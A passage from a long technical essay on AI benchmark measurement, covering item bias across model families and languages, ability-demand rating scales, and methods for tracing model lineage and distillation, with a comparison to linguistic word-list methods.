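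The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversing. Among near ties, however, reversals were common on four of the five benchmarks, and on those four none of the 1,000 random subsets produced as many reversals as the low-DIF items did. On MMLU-Pro the rate was close to the 50% expected by chance, even though the low-DIF items are half of the full test. So if a Qwen model leads a Llama model by half a point on MMLU-Pro, that lead is almost useless for predicting which would be ahead on the items that work most similarly across families.

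The result does not depend on the exact definition of a near tie. With a limit of five points instead of one, 23.6% of pairs on MMLU-Pro still reversed, compared with 4.5% on random items. On HellaSwag the figures were 7.4% and 2.2%. The excess of reversals over random items also remained on the four benchmarks when Zheng and Yang left out each family in turn, allowed only one model per uploader and family, or excluded models whose names suggested that they were merged or distilled from others.

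Low-DIF items might also be worse at separating strong models from weak ones, which would produce more reversals even without any family effect. To test this, Zheng and Yang drew new random subsets that matched the low-DIF items in discrimination as well. The excess fell only slightly, to between 14.2 and 24.0 points.

### How much of the effect comes from families

Part of the effect appears within families. When Zheng and Yang compared near ties between two models of the same family, low-DIF items again reversed more pairs than random items did, by just over 10 points on each of the four benchmarks. Choosing items with little DIF therefore affects all close comparisons. Between families, the excess is larger by 18.0 points on MMLU-Pro, 13.9 on MMLU, 9.3 on HellaSwag and 6.7 on BBH. The additional 6.7 points on BBH are well under half of the total excess on that benchmark.

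The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers estimate ability. Their main method approximates the item response model with a faster calculation. When they fitted an item response model directly, the excess fell from 28.6 to 23.1 points on MMLU-Pro, from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU, from 19.5 to 12.0 on HellaSwag and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH. The excess remained statistically significant on all four benchmarks, but there is no single correct figure for how many near ties depend on DIF.

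WinoGrande showed no significant excess under either method. It has only 1,267 items, so a one-point lead is about 13 answers, and scoring models on a random half of the items already reverses a third of the near ties. This noise would make a family effect harder to detect. But the DIF in its items recurs across both halves of the uploaders, so items can consistently favour particular families without making the order of close models less stable.

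No family's low-DIF scores were higher than its full scores on every benchmark. For the same Gemma models, they were 2.0 points higher on MMLU but 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag. The experiment therefore gives no reason to correct any family's scores. It also included no closed models, so it cannot show how DIF affects close comparisons between Claude, GPT and Gemini models. All five benchmarks are older tests with fixed answers, and MMLU-Pro shares content with MMLU, so the four positive results are not fully independent.

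It is also unclear why particular items favour particular families. Zheng and Yang took 250 items with high DIF in both halves and matched each with an ordinary item of the same subject and similar easiness. Two language models labelled all 500 items for ten features, including symbolic reasoning, wordplay and negation, without being told which items had high DIF. None of the features was reliably more common in the high-DIF items. A linguist can explain why Russian "ruka" is an inexact match for "hand", but nobody can yet explain these items in a comparable way. Finer features might still distinguish the high-DIF items, and Zheng and Yang did not check the labels against human experts.

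### Bias and unmodelled skill

An item has DIF if models of equal ability from different families perform differently on it, but testers have to estimate ability from the same test, which makes the method partly circular. Suppose a battery has 90 general items and 10 law items, and one family has trained heavily on legal texts. Its models solve as many of the general items as their rivals but far more of the law items. If the tester gives each model a single ability score, the general items largely determine it, and the law items appear to have DIF in this family's favour, even though nothing is wrong with them and the family does know more law.

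The tester can avoid this false alarm by estimating a second ability, for law, for each model, which makes the DIF disappear. But the DIF would also disappear if the family knew no more law than its rivals and had merely seen those 10 questions in training, because the extra ability would fit memorised answers just as well. Adding abilities therefore prevents some false alarms but can also hide real DIF.

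Zheng and Yang chose the number of abilities that best predicted answers they had held back, preferring fewer when the difference was small. This gave between 8 and 128 abilities per model, depending on the benchmark. In five of the ten cases (two halves of each of five benchmarks), the largest number they allowed gave the best predictions, so the description may still leave out some real skills.

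Zheng and Yang then tried to separate the two explanations by replacing low-DIF items with others that drew on the same mix of abilities, but they found too few suitable replacements. Under a strict standard of similarity, they found only 28 pairs in MMLU-Pro and one in MMLU. When they set no limit on how different the items could be, the excess remained large, but the paired items on MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU typically differed by 26 to 28 percentage points in the predicted chance of success, which is too much to call them equivalent. They therefore describe the low-DIF items as a way to check a ranking, and don't claim that these items measure ability better than the full benchmark.

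DIF can only show that an item departs from the pattern of the others, so it cannot detect a bias that all the items share. If every item in a battery put one family at the same disadvantage, perhaps because its models were unfamiliar with the answer format, the calculation would give that family a lower ability estimate.

To avoid this circularity, testers need evidence from outside the test. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they can intervene on the test-takers. They can change the order of the answer options and see whether the same model still answers correctly. They can also give all the models the same extra training on the type of task before testing them. If the gap between two families on an item closes after this training, unequal familiarity with the format is a better explanation than unequal ability.

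### The same items in other languages

Translated benchmarks allow a related test of invariance, in which the same models answer the same items in several languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* estimates the items' difficulties separately for each language and compares them. It uses the answers of 102 models to 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and of 103 models to 400 exam questions in seven languages.

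Items that were hard in one language tended to be hard in others, but the average correlation between two languages' difficulty rankings was only about 0.5 on both benchmarks. For the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong models from weak ones, was much less consistent, with an average correlation of about 0.1. An item that discriminates well in English may therefore not do so in Telugu. The difficulty of science and medical questions was more consistent across languages than that of questions on business, the humanities and the social sciences.

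Some of the instability comes from particular items. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the exam questions became significantly harder or easier than in English, beyond what the general difference between the languages would explain. The mathematics problems shifted by an average of 1.14 on the difficulty scale, enough to change a 50% chance of success to 24% or 76%. Swahili had the highest rate of these changes on the exam questions, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest rate on the mathematics problems, at 63%.

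Item difficulty is again hard to separate from model ability. If models do worse in Swahili, translation may have made the problems harder or the models may be less able in that language, and the paper calls the idea of equal ability across languages ill-defined. It assumes that the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings did not change, and measures the other items against them. This is reasonable, but if translation had made the stable items harder too, the method would record that change as a general difference between the languages.

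As in the experiment with families, rankings of models were more stable than individual items. The paper used the simplest item response model to choose half of the items in one language, then checked how well those items ranked other models in a second language. The correlation with the full test in that language was typically 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for the exam questions. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might give different results.

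The study does not compare families, but it suggests one way family DIF could arise. A question that is harder in Swahili only because of its translation would lower scores less for a family trained on more Swahili. Testers can correct some of this by checking each item and retranslating the unstable ones, much as linguists tighten the definition of a meaning that compilers have understood differently.

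### Tests made for people

Invariance is even less certain when a test was made for people. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such a test to an AI model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They argue that psychologists choose and weight the items in an exam or personality questionnaire according to how a particular population answers them, and that the scores keep their meaning only for that population.

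Their worked example comes from a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. One item asks people how much they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness, which is the strength of the link between the answer and the trait, is 0.60. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, in this case 36%.

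Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times. The loading was only 0.25 for open-mindedness, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and 0.24 for neuroticism. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. They conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality, whether because the item is flawed or because the model has no such trait.

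This example is narrower than the argument it supports. It treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people, although the runs differ only by chance and by the earlier answers that chance produced. Even if GPT-4 had a stable personality, its runs would not vary as different people do. Comparing many different models would better test whether the questionnaire can distinguish between them, but, as Sühr and colleagues say, it is not obvious which models would make up a representative sample. Thousands of models on public leaderboards descend from a few originals.

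Their warning about averages is more widely useful. People's average scores on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that chooses "agree a little" for everything gets a 4 on ordinary items and a 2 on items worded the opposite way, so its average is 3 if there are equally many of each. It would score like a typical person even if it understood none of the questions. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that a test measures the same thing in people and models.

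This objection also applies to school and professional exams. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually do many things that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a cited case does not exist. Passing predicts these untested skills in people because they tend to go together with the tested ones, but they need not go together in a model. The objection is to comparing models with people, so how people answer the exam matters much less if a tester uses it only to compare two models.

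Sühr and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's opposing view that benchmarks serve science well by ranking models, even if they measure no trait. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this evidence but add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data. Model families generally have different training data, so Hardt's argument is weaker for comparisons between them.

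### Rating what each item demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) presents 18 scales intended not to depend on which models take the test. They rate each item by what it requires of whoever attempts it. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how much work an item involves and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a common one. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess.

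Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A written rubric describes every level and gives three examples. Predicting where someone will look for a marble that someone else moved while they were away may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, the researchers take the items on which no other demand exceeds the demand for logical reasoning. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as that demand rises. The model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. This calculation uses only the model's own answers, so it needs no calibration panel, and adding or removing other models does not change the result. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, adds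 that a statistical search for differences between models will miss any ability that all models of a generation have or all lack.

The scales explain why a model can score very differently on two tests that supposedly both measure mathematical reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem has demands of 2, 1 and 0 respectively on those scales, while a typical problem on the hard version of OlymMATH has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

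The ratings also show that many benchmarks test something other than what their makers intended. Zhou and colleagues held that a benchmark should place a wide range of demands on the abilities it is meant to test and low demands on others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. One benchmark of medical calculations, for instance, mainly tested whether a model could pick out the relevant details from a long text. The researchers chose their own thresholds for "wide" and "low", but the medical benchmark's label is clearly misleading.

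The main evidence for the scales is that they predict results. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would solve it. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict the same thing from the questions' text did as well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new tasks, at 0.79, and fell much further behind on new benchmarks.

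This is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about the items, but weaker evidence for measurement invariance, because each model had its own prediction program. The program for one model could learn that logical demands matter most, while the program for another could learn that knowledge does. To test invariance, researchers would have to check whether models from different families with the same ability profile succeed equally often on items with the same ratings.

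### The judgement left in the rubrics

The rubrics don't require a calibration panel, but they do require other choices, the first of which is what to rate. Zhou and colleagues adapted seven abilities from an earlier list of 14 and divided some of them further after several rounds of discussion. They kept two abilities separate if they could imagine many tasks that needed a high level of one but not the other. In an earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), they explain that some human abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, are not very informative about AI systems. They therefore agree with Sühr and colleagues that concepts from human psychology need checking before anyone applies them to models, though they keep more of these concepts.

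It is unclear how much the choice of scales matters. The *Nature* paper reports that smaller sets of scales and two rival classifications explained and predicted results much less well than the full set. But the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice is "not that relevant", provided researchers test how well the scales predict each model's results and keep the useful ones. The two claims are hard to reconcile, unless the second applies only to lists that are already rich enough.

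The levels also involve judgement. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The researchers estimated from education statistics that each level up reduces the number of people who can answer by a factor of about ten, and they applied this rule of thumb to all the other scales. The scales therefore still refer to a population of people, although they are independent of any population of models. The researchers have not yet calibrated the rule by testing people, so level 4 in logical reasoning and level 4 in natural science are equally demanding only if the rule holds for both.

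Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 items. Their agreement with each other averaged 0.83 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. After they discussed their differences, GPT-4o's agreement with their verdict averaged 0.86. Some of the early disagreements came from cultural background, unfamiliar English words, gaps in knowledge and tiredness. People who hadn't helped write the rubrics might agree less. The choice of GPT-4o seems less important, since DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human verdict nearly as well and had similar predictive power.

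The 15 models in the *Nature* paper were already old when it came out. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, applies the scales to 21 models and finds that the best have passed level 5 on every scale. No item is rated above 5, so scores above 5 depend on extrapolation. The items are text only, the models had no tools, and none of the models is a Claude model.

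The post also describes a problem with models with uneven abilities. An item might need level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a model might have an ability of 6 in mathematics but only 1 in natural science. The model will probably fail for lack of scientific knowledge. But because mathematics is the item's highest demand, the method counts the failure against the model's mathematics score, not its natural science score. Two families with equal mathematical ability could therefore get different mathematics scores because one knows less science.

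Another of the post's examples shows why a rating may not fit every family. An item asks for the distance between two little-known villages and supplies documents from which a model can work it out. One model might need careful reading and geometry, while another might remember the distance. The rubric assigns the item a single set of demands, even though the item would test calculation in the first model and memory in the second.

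## Using a fixed set of prompts to find which models are related

The closest AI counterpart to a Swadesh comparison checks only whether models complete the same prompts in the same way, so unlike a test of ability, it needs no answer key. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, took the method from population genetics, as earlier researchers had done to study languages and folk tales. They expected it to work because developers usually fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data) rather than start from scratch, and the new model keeps much of the old one's behaviour.

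### Prompts as genes

Geneticists can compare populations by how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is in each of them. In PhyloLM, a model takes the place of a population, a prompt takes the place of a gene, and the possible completions of the prompt are its alleles. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Give each prompt to each model many times and record the completions.
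3. Work out how often each model gives each completion.
4. Calculate the similarity, S, of every pair of models.
5. Convert S into a distance, D = −ln S, and build a tree from the distances.

The similarity formula comes from the geneticist Masatoshi Nei:

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the proportions of the time that the two models give a particular completion, and each sum covers every completion of every prompt. S is 1 if all the proportions are the same and 0 if the models have no completions in common. Here is an invented example with two models, two prompts and two possible completions of each:

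| Prompt | Completion | Model X | Model Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 1 | B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.98. The squared proportions add up to 1.20 for X and 1.34 for Y, and √(1.20 × 1.34) is 1.27. So S is 0.98 / 1.27, or 0.77, and D is 0.26. S would be 0.94 with only the first prompt and 0.64 with only the second, so with this few prompts the result depends heavily on which ones the researcher picks.

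Repeated sampling avoids the linguists' trouble with synonyms, because each completion counts in proportion to how often the model gives it. But each prompt needs many samples. Suppose every prompt has ten equally likely completions. With one sample per prompt from each model, a model and an exact copy of it would agree on about one prompt in ten, so S would be about 0.1 instead of 1. With 32 samples per prompt, S would be about 0.78.

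PhyloLM counts two completions as a match only if they are identical, so it has no equivalent of judging cognates, the step that takes the most skill in comparing languages. Under this rule, English "tooth" and French "dent" would not match, even though they are cognates.

### What PhyloLM recovered

Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, sampling 32 responses to each of 128 prompts. This takes 4,096 short queries per model and uses about a tenth as much text as running the MMLU benchmark.

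The clearest check of PhyloLM used nine Mistral-family models whose ancestry had been disclosed by their developers. Five of the nine had no descendants in the set. Using only those five models' completions, PhyloLM reconstructed the correct tree, with two models descended from OpenChat 3.5 on one branch, two descended from OpenHermes 2.5 on another and the fifth by itself. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, since five models can form only 15 different trees if the position of the root doesn't matter.

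On the full set of open models, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters, and the Llama cluster split further by version and size. But the method got some known relationships wrong. On prompts made from computer code, Falcon-7B seemed closer to Falcon-40B, a larger model that is neither its ancestor nor its descendant, than to its own fine-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. A small Qwen chat model resembled almost no other model, perhaps because fine-tuning had erased much of what it had learned before. Heavy fine-tuning can hide descent, much as languages that replace their basic words quickly look less closely related than they are.

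Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks. They fitted the prediction to all families but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each family. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68. The correlations ranged from 0.88 for MMLU to 0.43 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, both with mathematical prompts. Within single families the average was 0.64, but some results were very unstable. For the Mistral models on HellaSwag, for example, the correlation was 0.79 with mathematical prompts and 0.09 with code.

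This success raises a doubt about using PhyloLM to trace descent. The family left out has few or no relatives among the models used for the fit, so the prediction must rely mostly on similarities between unrelated models. If equally able models tend to complete prompts alike, some of the similarity that PhyloLM measures comes from ability rather than ancestry.

### How much the choice of prompts matters

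Yax and colleagues describe their selection of prompts as "somehow arbitrary", and critics said the same of Swadesh's meanings. They wanted prompts that different models would complete in moderately different ways. If every model gave the same completion, they would all look identical, and if no two ever agreed, they would all look equally distant. They took random lines from a collection of mathematical web pages and a set of programming solutions, and cut each line off at a random point between the 20th and 100th characters.

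To test how much the selection mattered, they drew eight sets of prompts at each of several sizes and compared the similarities that each set produced. The similarities varied less with larger sets. With the settings they chose, the typical spread was about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. To save money, they measured this only on five small OpenAI models, so the spread may be different for other models. Swadesh could not have made this calculation, because he never drew his meanings at random from a larger stock.

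The spread doesn't account for the choice of prompt stock, but comparing mathematics with code partly tests the effect of that choice. The main families separated on both. Code made all the models look more alike, probably because its strict format leaves fewer ways to continue a line. Three successive OpenAI models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, were only vaguely similar on the mathematical prompts. On code, 002 and 003 were almost the same and 001 was some way off. OpenAI had built 002 and 003 from a model trained on code. A single pooled set of prompts would have hidden this difference between mathematics and code, just as a single word list can hide the contrast between stable and unstable meanings.

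*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of prompts matters on many more models. The researchers collected whole responses from 305 models, used another AI model to turn the meaning of each response into numbers, and condensed these into a short profile of each model. When they computed the profiles from two sets of prompts with no questions in common, the distances between models had a correlation of 0.78. They conclude that the structure does not depend on the prompts. That is too strong, since this correlation leaves about 39% of the variation unexplained, and some of that must come from the prompts.

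The choice of prompts seems to matter little for the simpler question of whether two models are related at all. Wu and colleagues tested this on 83 pairs with a documented relationship on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 83 random pairs. Using their profiles, they correctly classified 92% of the pairs in a test portion when the prompts came from ordinary benchmarks, and 95% when each prompt was a string of 100 random words. PhyloLM classified 74% correctly. But random pairs are fairly easy to recognise as unrelated, and each test portion had only about 33 pairs.

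So prompt sets have the same weakness as word lists, but it is milder. Broad families stay the same when the items change, while the finer branches are less stable. Prompts are also much easier to replace than meanings. A researcher who doubts a result can draw another 128 prompts and repeat the comparison within hours, but a linguist may have no more speakers to ask.

### Tokenizers and chat formats

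The objection about missing equivalents has a counterpart in how language models split text. Each model's tokenizer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt about a US president called Joe, one model may produce "Biden" as a single token while another produces "Bi" and then "den". If PhyloLM compared first tokens, it would record a mismatch even though both models gave the same name.

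Yax and colleagues therefore have each model generate at least four tokens. They join these together and compare only the first four characters, which are "Bide" for both models. Everything after the fourth character is ignored, so different words such as "compare" and "complain" can match. Wu and colleagues criticise the method for this, and suspect that it misses patterns that only show in whole sentences. When they limited their test to models with the same tokenizer, so that PhyloLM could compare whole tokens, it still got only 76% right, against 83% to 87% for their own profiles. But PhyloLM's accuracy varied by about 14 points between runs, so this gap may be due to chance.

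Another solution is for the researcher to supply the texts instead of having the models write them. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models by the probabilities they assign to such texts. The probability of a whole text can be calculated however a tokenizer divides it. The method requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

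Closed models are harder to compare. Yax and colleagues could get plain completions from only 14 of the 45. The other 31 were available only through chat interfaces, which add hidden markers around the prompt, so those models were in effect completing a different text. In the published examples, GPT-4 often starts a reply instead of continuing the fragment, so the four characters recorded for it are the beginning of "I'm" or "To solve". When Yax and colleagues put all the models in one tree, the chat models grouped on one branch regardless of family. They accessed Mistral 7B in both ways, and its two entries did not appear close together.

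They dealt with this by making separate trees for the two kinds of access. In the chat tree, models from the same developer again clustered together, with Google's PaLM and Gemini on the same branch. But nobody can use the two trees to judge whether a closed chat model descends from an open one, which is what a developer who suspects copying would want to know. Researchers who control the model can leave out the chat markers, which improved the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' method by one to three points.

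### Shared data and obvious completions

Like words, completions can resemble each other for reasons other than descent, such as shared training data. OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model came out close together in PhyloLM's tree, although none of them descends from another. Each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Similarly, two languages that have both borrowed from Latin can share many words without being closely related. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, also warn that models with similar training data could produce false alarms.

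Even a shared mistake can be weak evidence that two models are related. Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. If both models produce the same rare invention, such as the title of a book that doesn't exist, that is still good evidence of a common source, but the source may be a document in both models' training data.

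Prompts with one obvious completion cause a different kind of false resemblance. Almost any model will complete "May the force be with" with "you". If we add this prompt to the worked example, and both models always answer "you", their similarity rises from 0.77 to 0.87 even though their relationship hasn't changed. Pointing signs cause the same problem in comparisons of sign languages, because they match whether or not the languages are related.

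Nei's formula makes this worse because it squares the proportions. A prompt that a model always completes the same way adds 1 to the model's sum of squares, while one with ten equally likely completions adds 0.1. The obvious prompt therefore counts about ten times as much, whereas every slot on Swadesh's list counts equally. Yax and colleagues tried to avoid obvious prompts by using recent test material, which models were less likely to have memorised. Nikolić and colleagues excluded openings such as "To be or not to".

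Some coincidental agreement always remains, so Nikolić and colleagues measure it. They count how often a model gives the same first token as its suspected parent and how often it does so with several control models that are not its parents. They conclude that the model descends from the suspect only if the two agree significantly more often than the model agrees with any control. Holman and colleagues corrected for chance in a similar way when they ranked Swadesh's meanings by stability. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test found were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The test's weak point is the choice of controls. If the model and the suspect learned from the same web pages and the controls did not, the controls will underestimate how often the two would agree without being related.

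*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that most such methods either rely on thresholds set by experience or name the most similar candidate. The second approach is risky when the true parent is not among the candidates, because one of them will always be the most similar.

### What counts as related

Wu and colleagues examined pairs of models that their method classified as related although Hugging Face recorded no relationship. They argue that many of these models are in fact related and that the records are incomplete. Most of the 15 examples they list pair one Qwen-based model with another. But at least three pair models from different developers, including an older Falcon model and a Qwen coding model, and incomplete records are a less convincing explanation for those.

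Whether even the Qwen pairs count as related depends on the definition. *Stemma* (2026) counts models as related only if they are identical or linked by derivation, however similar their architecture, training or performance. By that standard, two generations of Qwen with the same developer and much the same data are unrelated unless one started from the other or both started from a common parent. They belong to one model family in the everyday sense, but perhaps not by descent. Linguists seldom need this distinction because languages have no developer who could build a second one from scratch out of the same materials.

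### Training on another model's answers

The nearest AI equivalent of direct borrowing is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, made 19 students from three teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. Comparing the wording of answers identified the right teacher for every student of Llama 3.3 but for none of the students of GPT-OSS-120B. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, also found overlap in wording unreliable, though students picked up their teachers' habitual sequences of parts of speech. So distillation can make two models look related, but a method that compares wording may miss it.

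Rawat and colleagues got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself and measuring how much more likely it had become to give each candidate teacher's answers. This identified the teacher for all 19 students, and in one experiment 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace. Similarly, a linguist can compare English from before and after the Norman Conquest, and the French words that appear only in the later English are evidently loans.

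The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven publicly released models known to have learned from it. But when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, the method failed for all seven. The reasoning of many closed models is hidden, so they would be hard to identify as teachers.

For QwQ-32B, a Qwen model released in March 2025, the closest match among nine candidates was again DeepSeek-R1, released that January. Rawat and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a preview version from the previous November, so the resemblance arose between the two releases. They treat the result as preliminary because the candidate teachers may have learned from each other. If the result is right, QwQ-32B descends from Qwen models but also borrowed something from DeepSeek, and a tree cannot show both descent and borrowing.

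Linguists distinguish borrowed words from inherited ones mainly by looking at regular sound changes. The best equivalent for models is to examine their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a weight-based score that distinguished fine-tuned descendants from distilled students, even though both can behave like the original. The score can't be used on closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

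### Parent or child

The similarity S is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two related models is the parent. Another limitation is that PhyloLM's tree puts every model at the tip of a branch. That suits living languages, whose common ancestor is usually no longer spoken. But Mistral 7B is still in use alongside its descendants, and in a correct family tree it would be at the fork. When Yax and colleagues repeated the Mistral reconstruction with code prompts, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place.

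*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to infer which of two related models descends from the other. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's examples, and its descendants largely inherit the increase. If one model shows this increase for mathematics only, and the other for both mathematics and summarising, the second is more likely to be the child.

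The researchers built 25 small family trees with known histories, each with seven or nine models, and counted how often each method correctly identified a model's parent. Every method was given the root model.

| Method | Using the actual training examples | Using similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in probability | 74% | 56% |
| Similarity of output | 62% | 51% |
| Assuming that every model descends directly from the root | 32% | 32% |

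The choice of items matters far more here than it did for recognising broad families. Replacing the training examples with others of the same kind lowered the first method's score by 18 points. With the replacements, it found only 23% of the parents in the trees that began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whereas simply assuming that every model came directly from the root would have found 33%. Comparing the models' weights recovered every parent–child link but did not show which model was the parent.

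Developers make merged models by combining the weights of two or more parent models. None of these methods can place a merged model, because they produce trees in which each model has only one parent.

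## Items chosen because particular models failed or differed on them

Related models often resemble each other in their mistakes as well as in their correct answers. This helps trace their descent, but it causes trouble when testers use some models' past results to choose items for a capability battery. Testers have good reason to choose items this way, because it replaces one person's judgement with data, much as Holman and colleagues used word matches within known language groups to rank Swadesh's meanings. But the battery then depends on which models were on the calibration panel.

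Some testers make a test harder by keeping the items that panel models fail. Others make it cheaper to run by keeping a small subset that predicts the panel's scores on the full test. Either method can produce a selection effect, a difference in results caused by how the testers chose the items rather than by what the models can do.

### Three equally able models

Suppose that models A1 and A2 belong to one family and B1 to another, and that each solves 500 of 1,000 items. To make the test harder, a tester keeps only the 500 items that A1 failed. A2 also failed 400 of these and B1 failed 300, so A2 solves 100 items on the new test and B1 solves 200.

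| Model | Full test | Items that A1 failed | Items that A1 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| A2 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| B1 | 50% | 40% | 60% |

A1's zero is expected, and a careful tester would leave A1 out of the ranking. The problem with A2's score is less obvious, because A2's results were not used to choose the items, yet it scores 20 points below an equally able model. This bias can outweigh a real difference in ability. If A2 solved 600 of the 1,000 items, and A1 had also failed 320 of the 400 that A2 failed, A2 would score 36% on the harder test. B1 would still score 40%, although A2 is ten points better on the full test.

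The last column shows that the bias reverses if the tester keeps the items that A1 solved. The size of the bias depends on how many more failures A1 shares with its relatives than with other models. If A2 shared only 300 failures with A1, as B1 does, A2 and B1 would both score 40% and the filter would put only A1 at a disadvantage. To know whether the filter is unfair to a family, testers have to find out by experiment whether models in that family tend to fail the same items.

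The same thing could happen with a word list. If a linguist kept only the meanings for which English and German have unrelated words, English would seem unrelated to German. Scots, the closest relative of English, would also seem unrelated to German for most of those meanings.

### Filtering with 18 different models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four English tests with each of 18 models in turn. Two of the tests cover whether one sentence follows from another, and two consist of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The filtering model first converts every item into a list of numbers, from which many simple classifiers predict the right answers. The procedure removes the items that enough of the classifiers get right, then repeats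 with the rest until few items are left to remove.

Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder for all the models. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, one of the sentence tests. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

The order of the models also changed with the filter. On the commonsense tests, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but on the sentence tests the strongest filters badly distorted the order. Part of this is probably noise, because when a filter leaves nearly all the models scoring between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places.

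When the filter and the tested model came from the same original, nearly all the models fell several places, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall. None rose. Noise is a poor explanation for this, because it should have moved some of them up. Phang and colleagues had trained the filtering copy and the tested copy separately from the same starting model, so the two are more like A1 and A2 than like a single model tested on items it had filtered itself.

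Five people had labelled each item in the sentence tests, and they agreed less on the items that survived stronger filters. Such items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Keeping only the items that a model fails can quickly concentrate labelling mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key, and that a model finds the true answer to 95% of both the sound and the faulty items. It fails 49 of the 980 sound items, and it is marked wrong on 19 of the 20 faulty ones because its true answers don't match the key. Wrong keys affect 2% of the full test but 28% of the 68 items that the model appears to fail.

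In a related method, people write new items and keep those that a particular model fails. For ANLI, another sentence test, they wrote items against BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. Phang and colleagues tried several models on the later rounds. Most scored at about the level of guessing, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. A model that knew nothing would score at the level of guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the writers had found errors particular to RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues tested only two of the models that writers had worked against, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

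Zheng and Yang's experiment on near ties used two well-known benchmarks built with such filtering, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Only one of them showed a clear family effect, so filtering alone does not explain that effect.

### A grammar test with a panel of five

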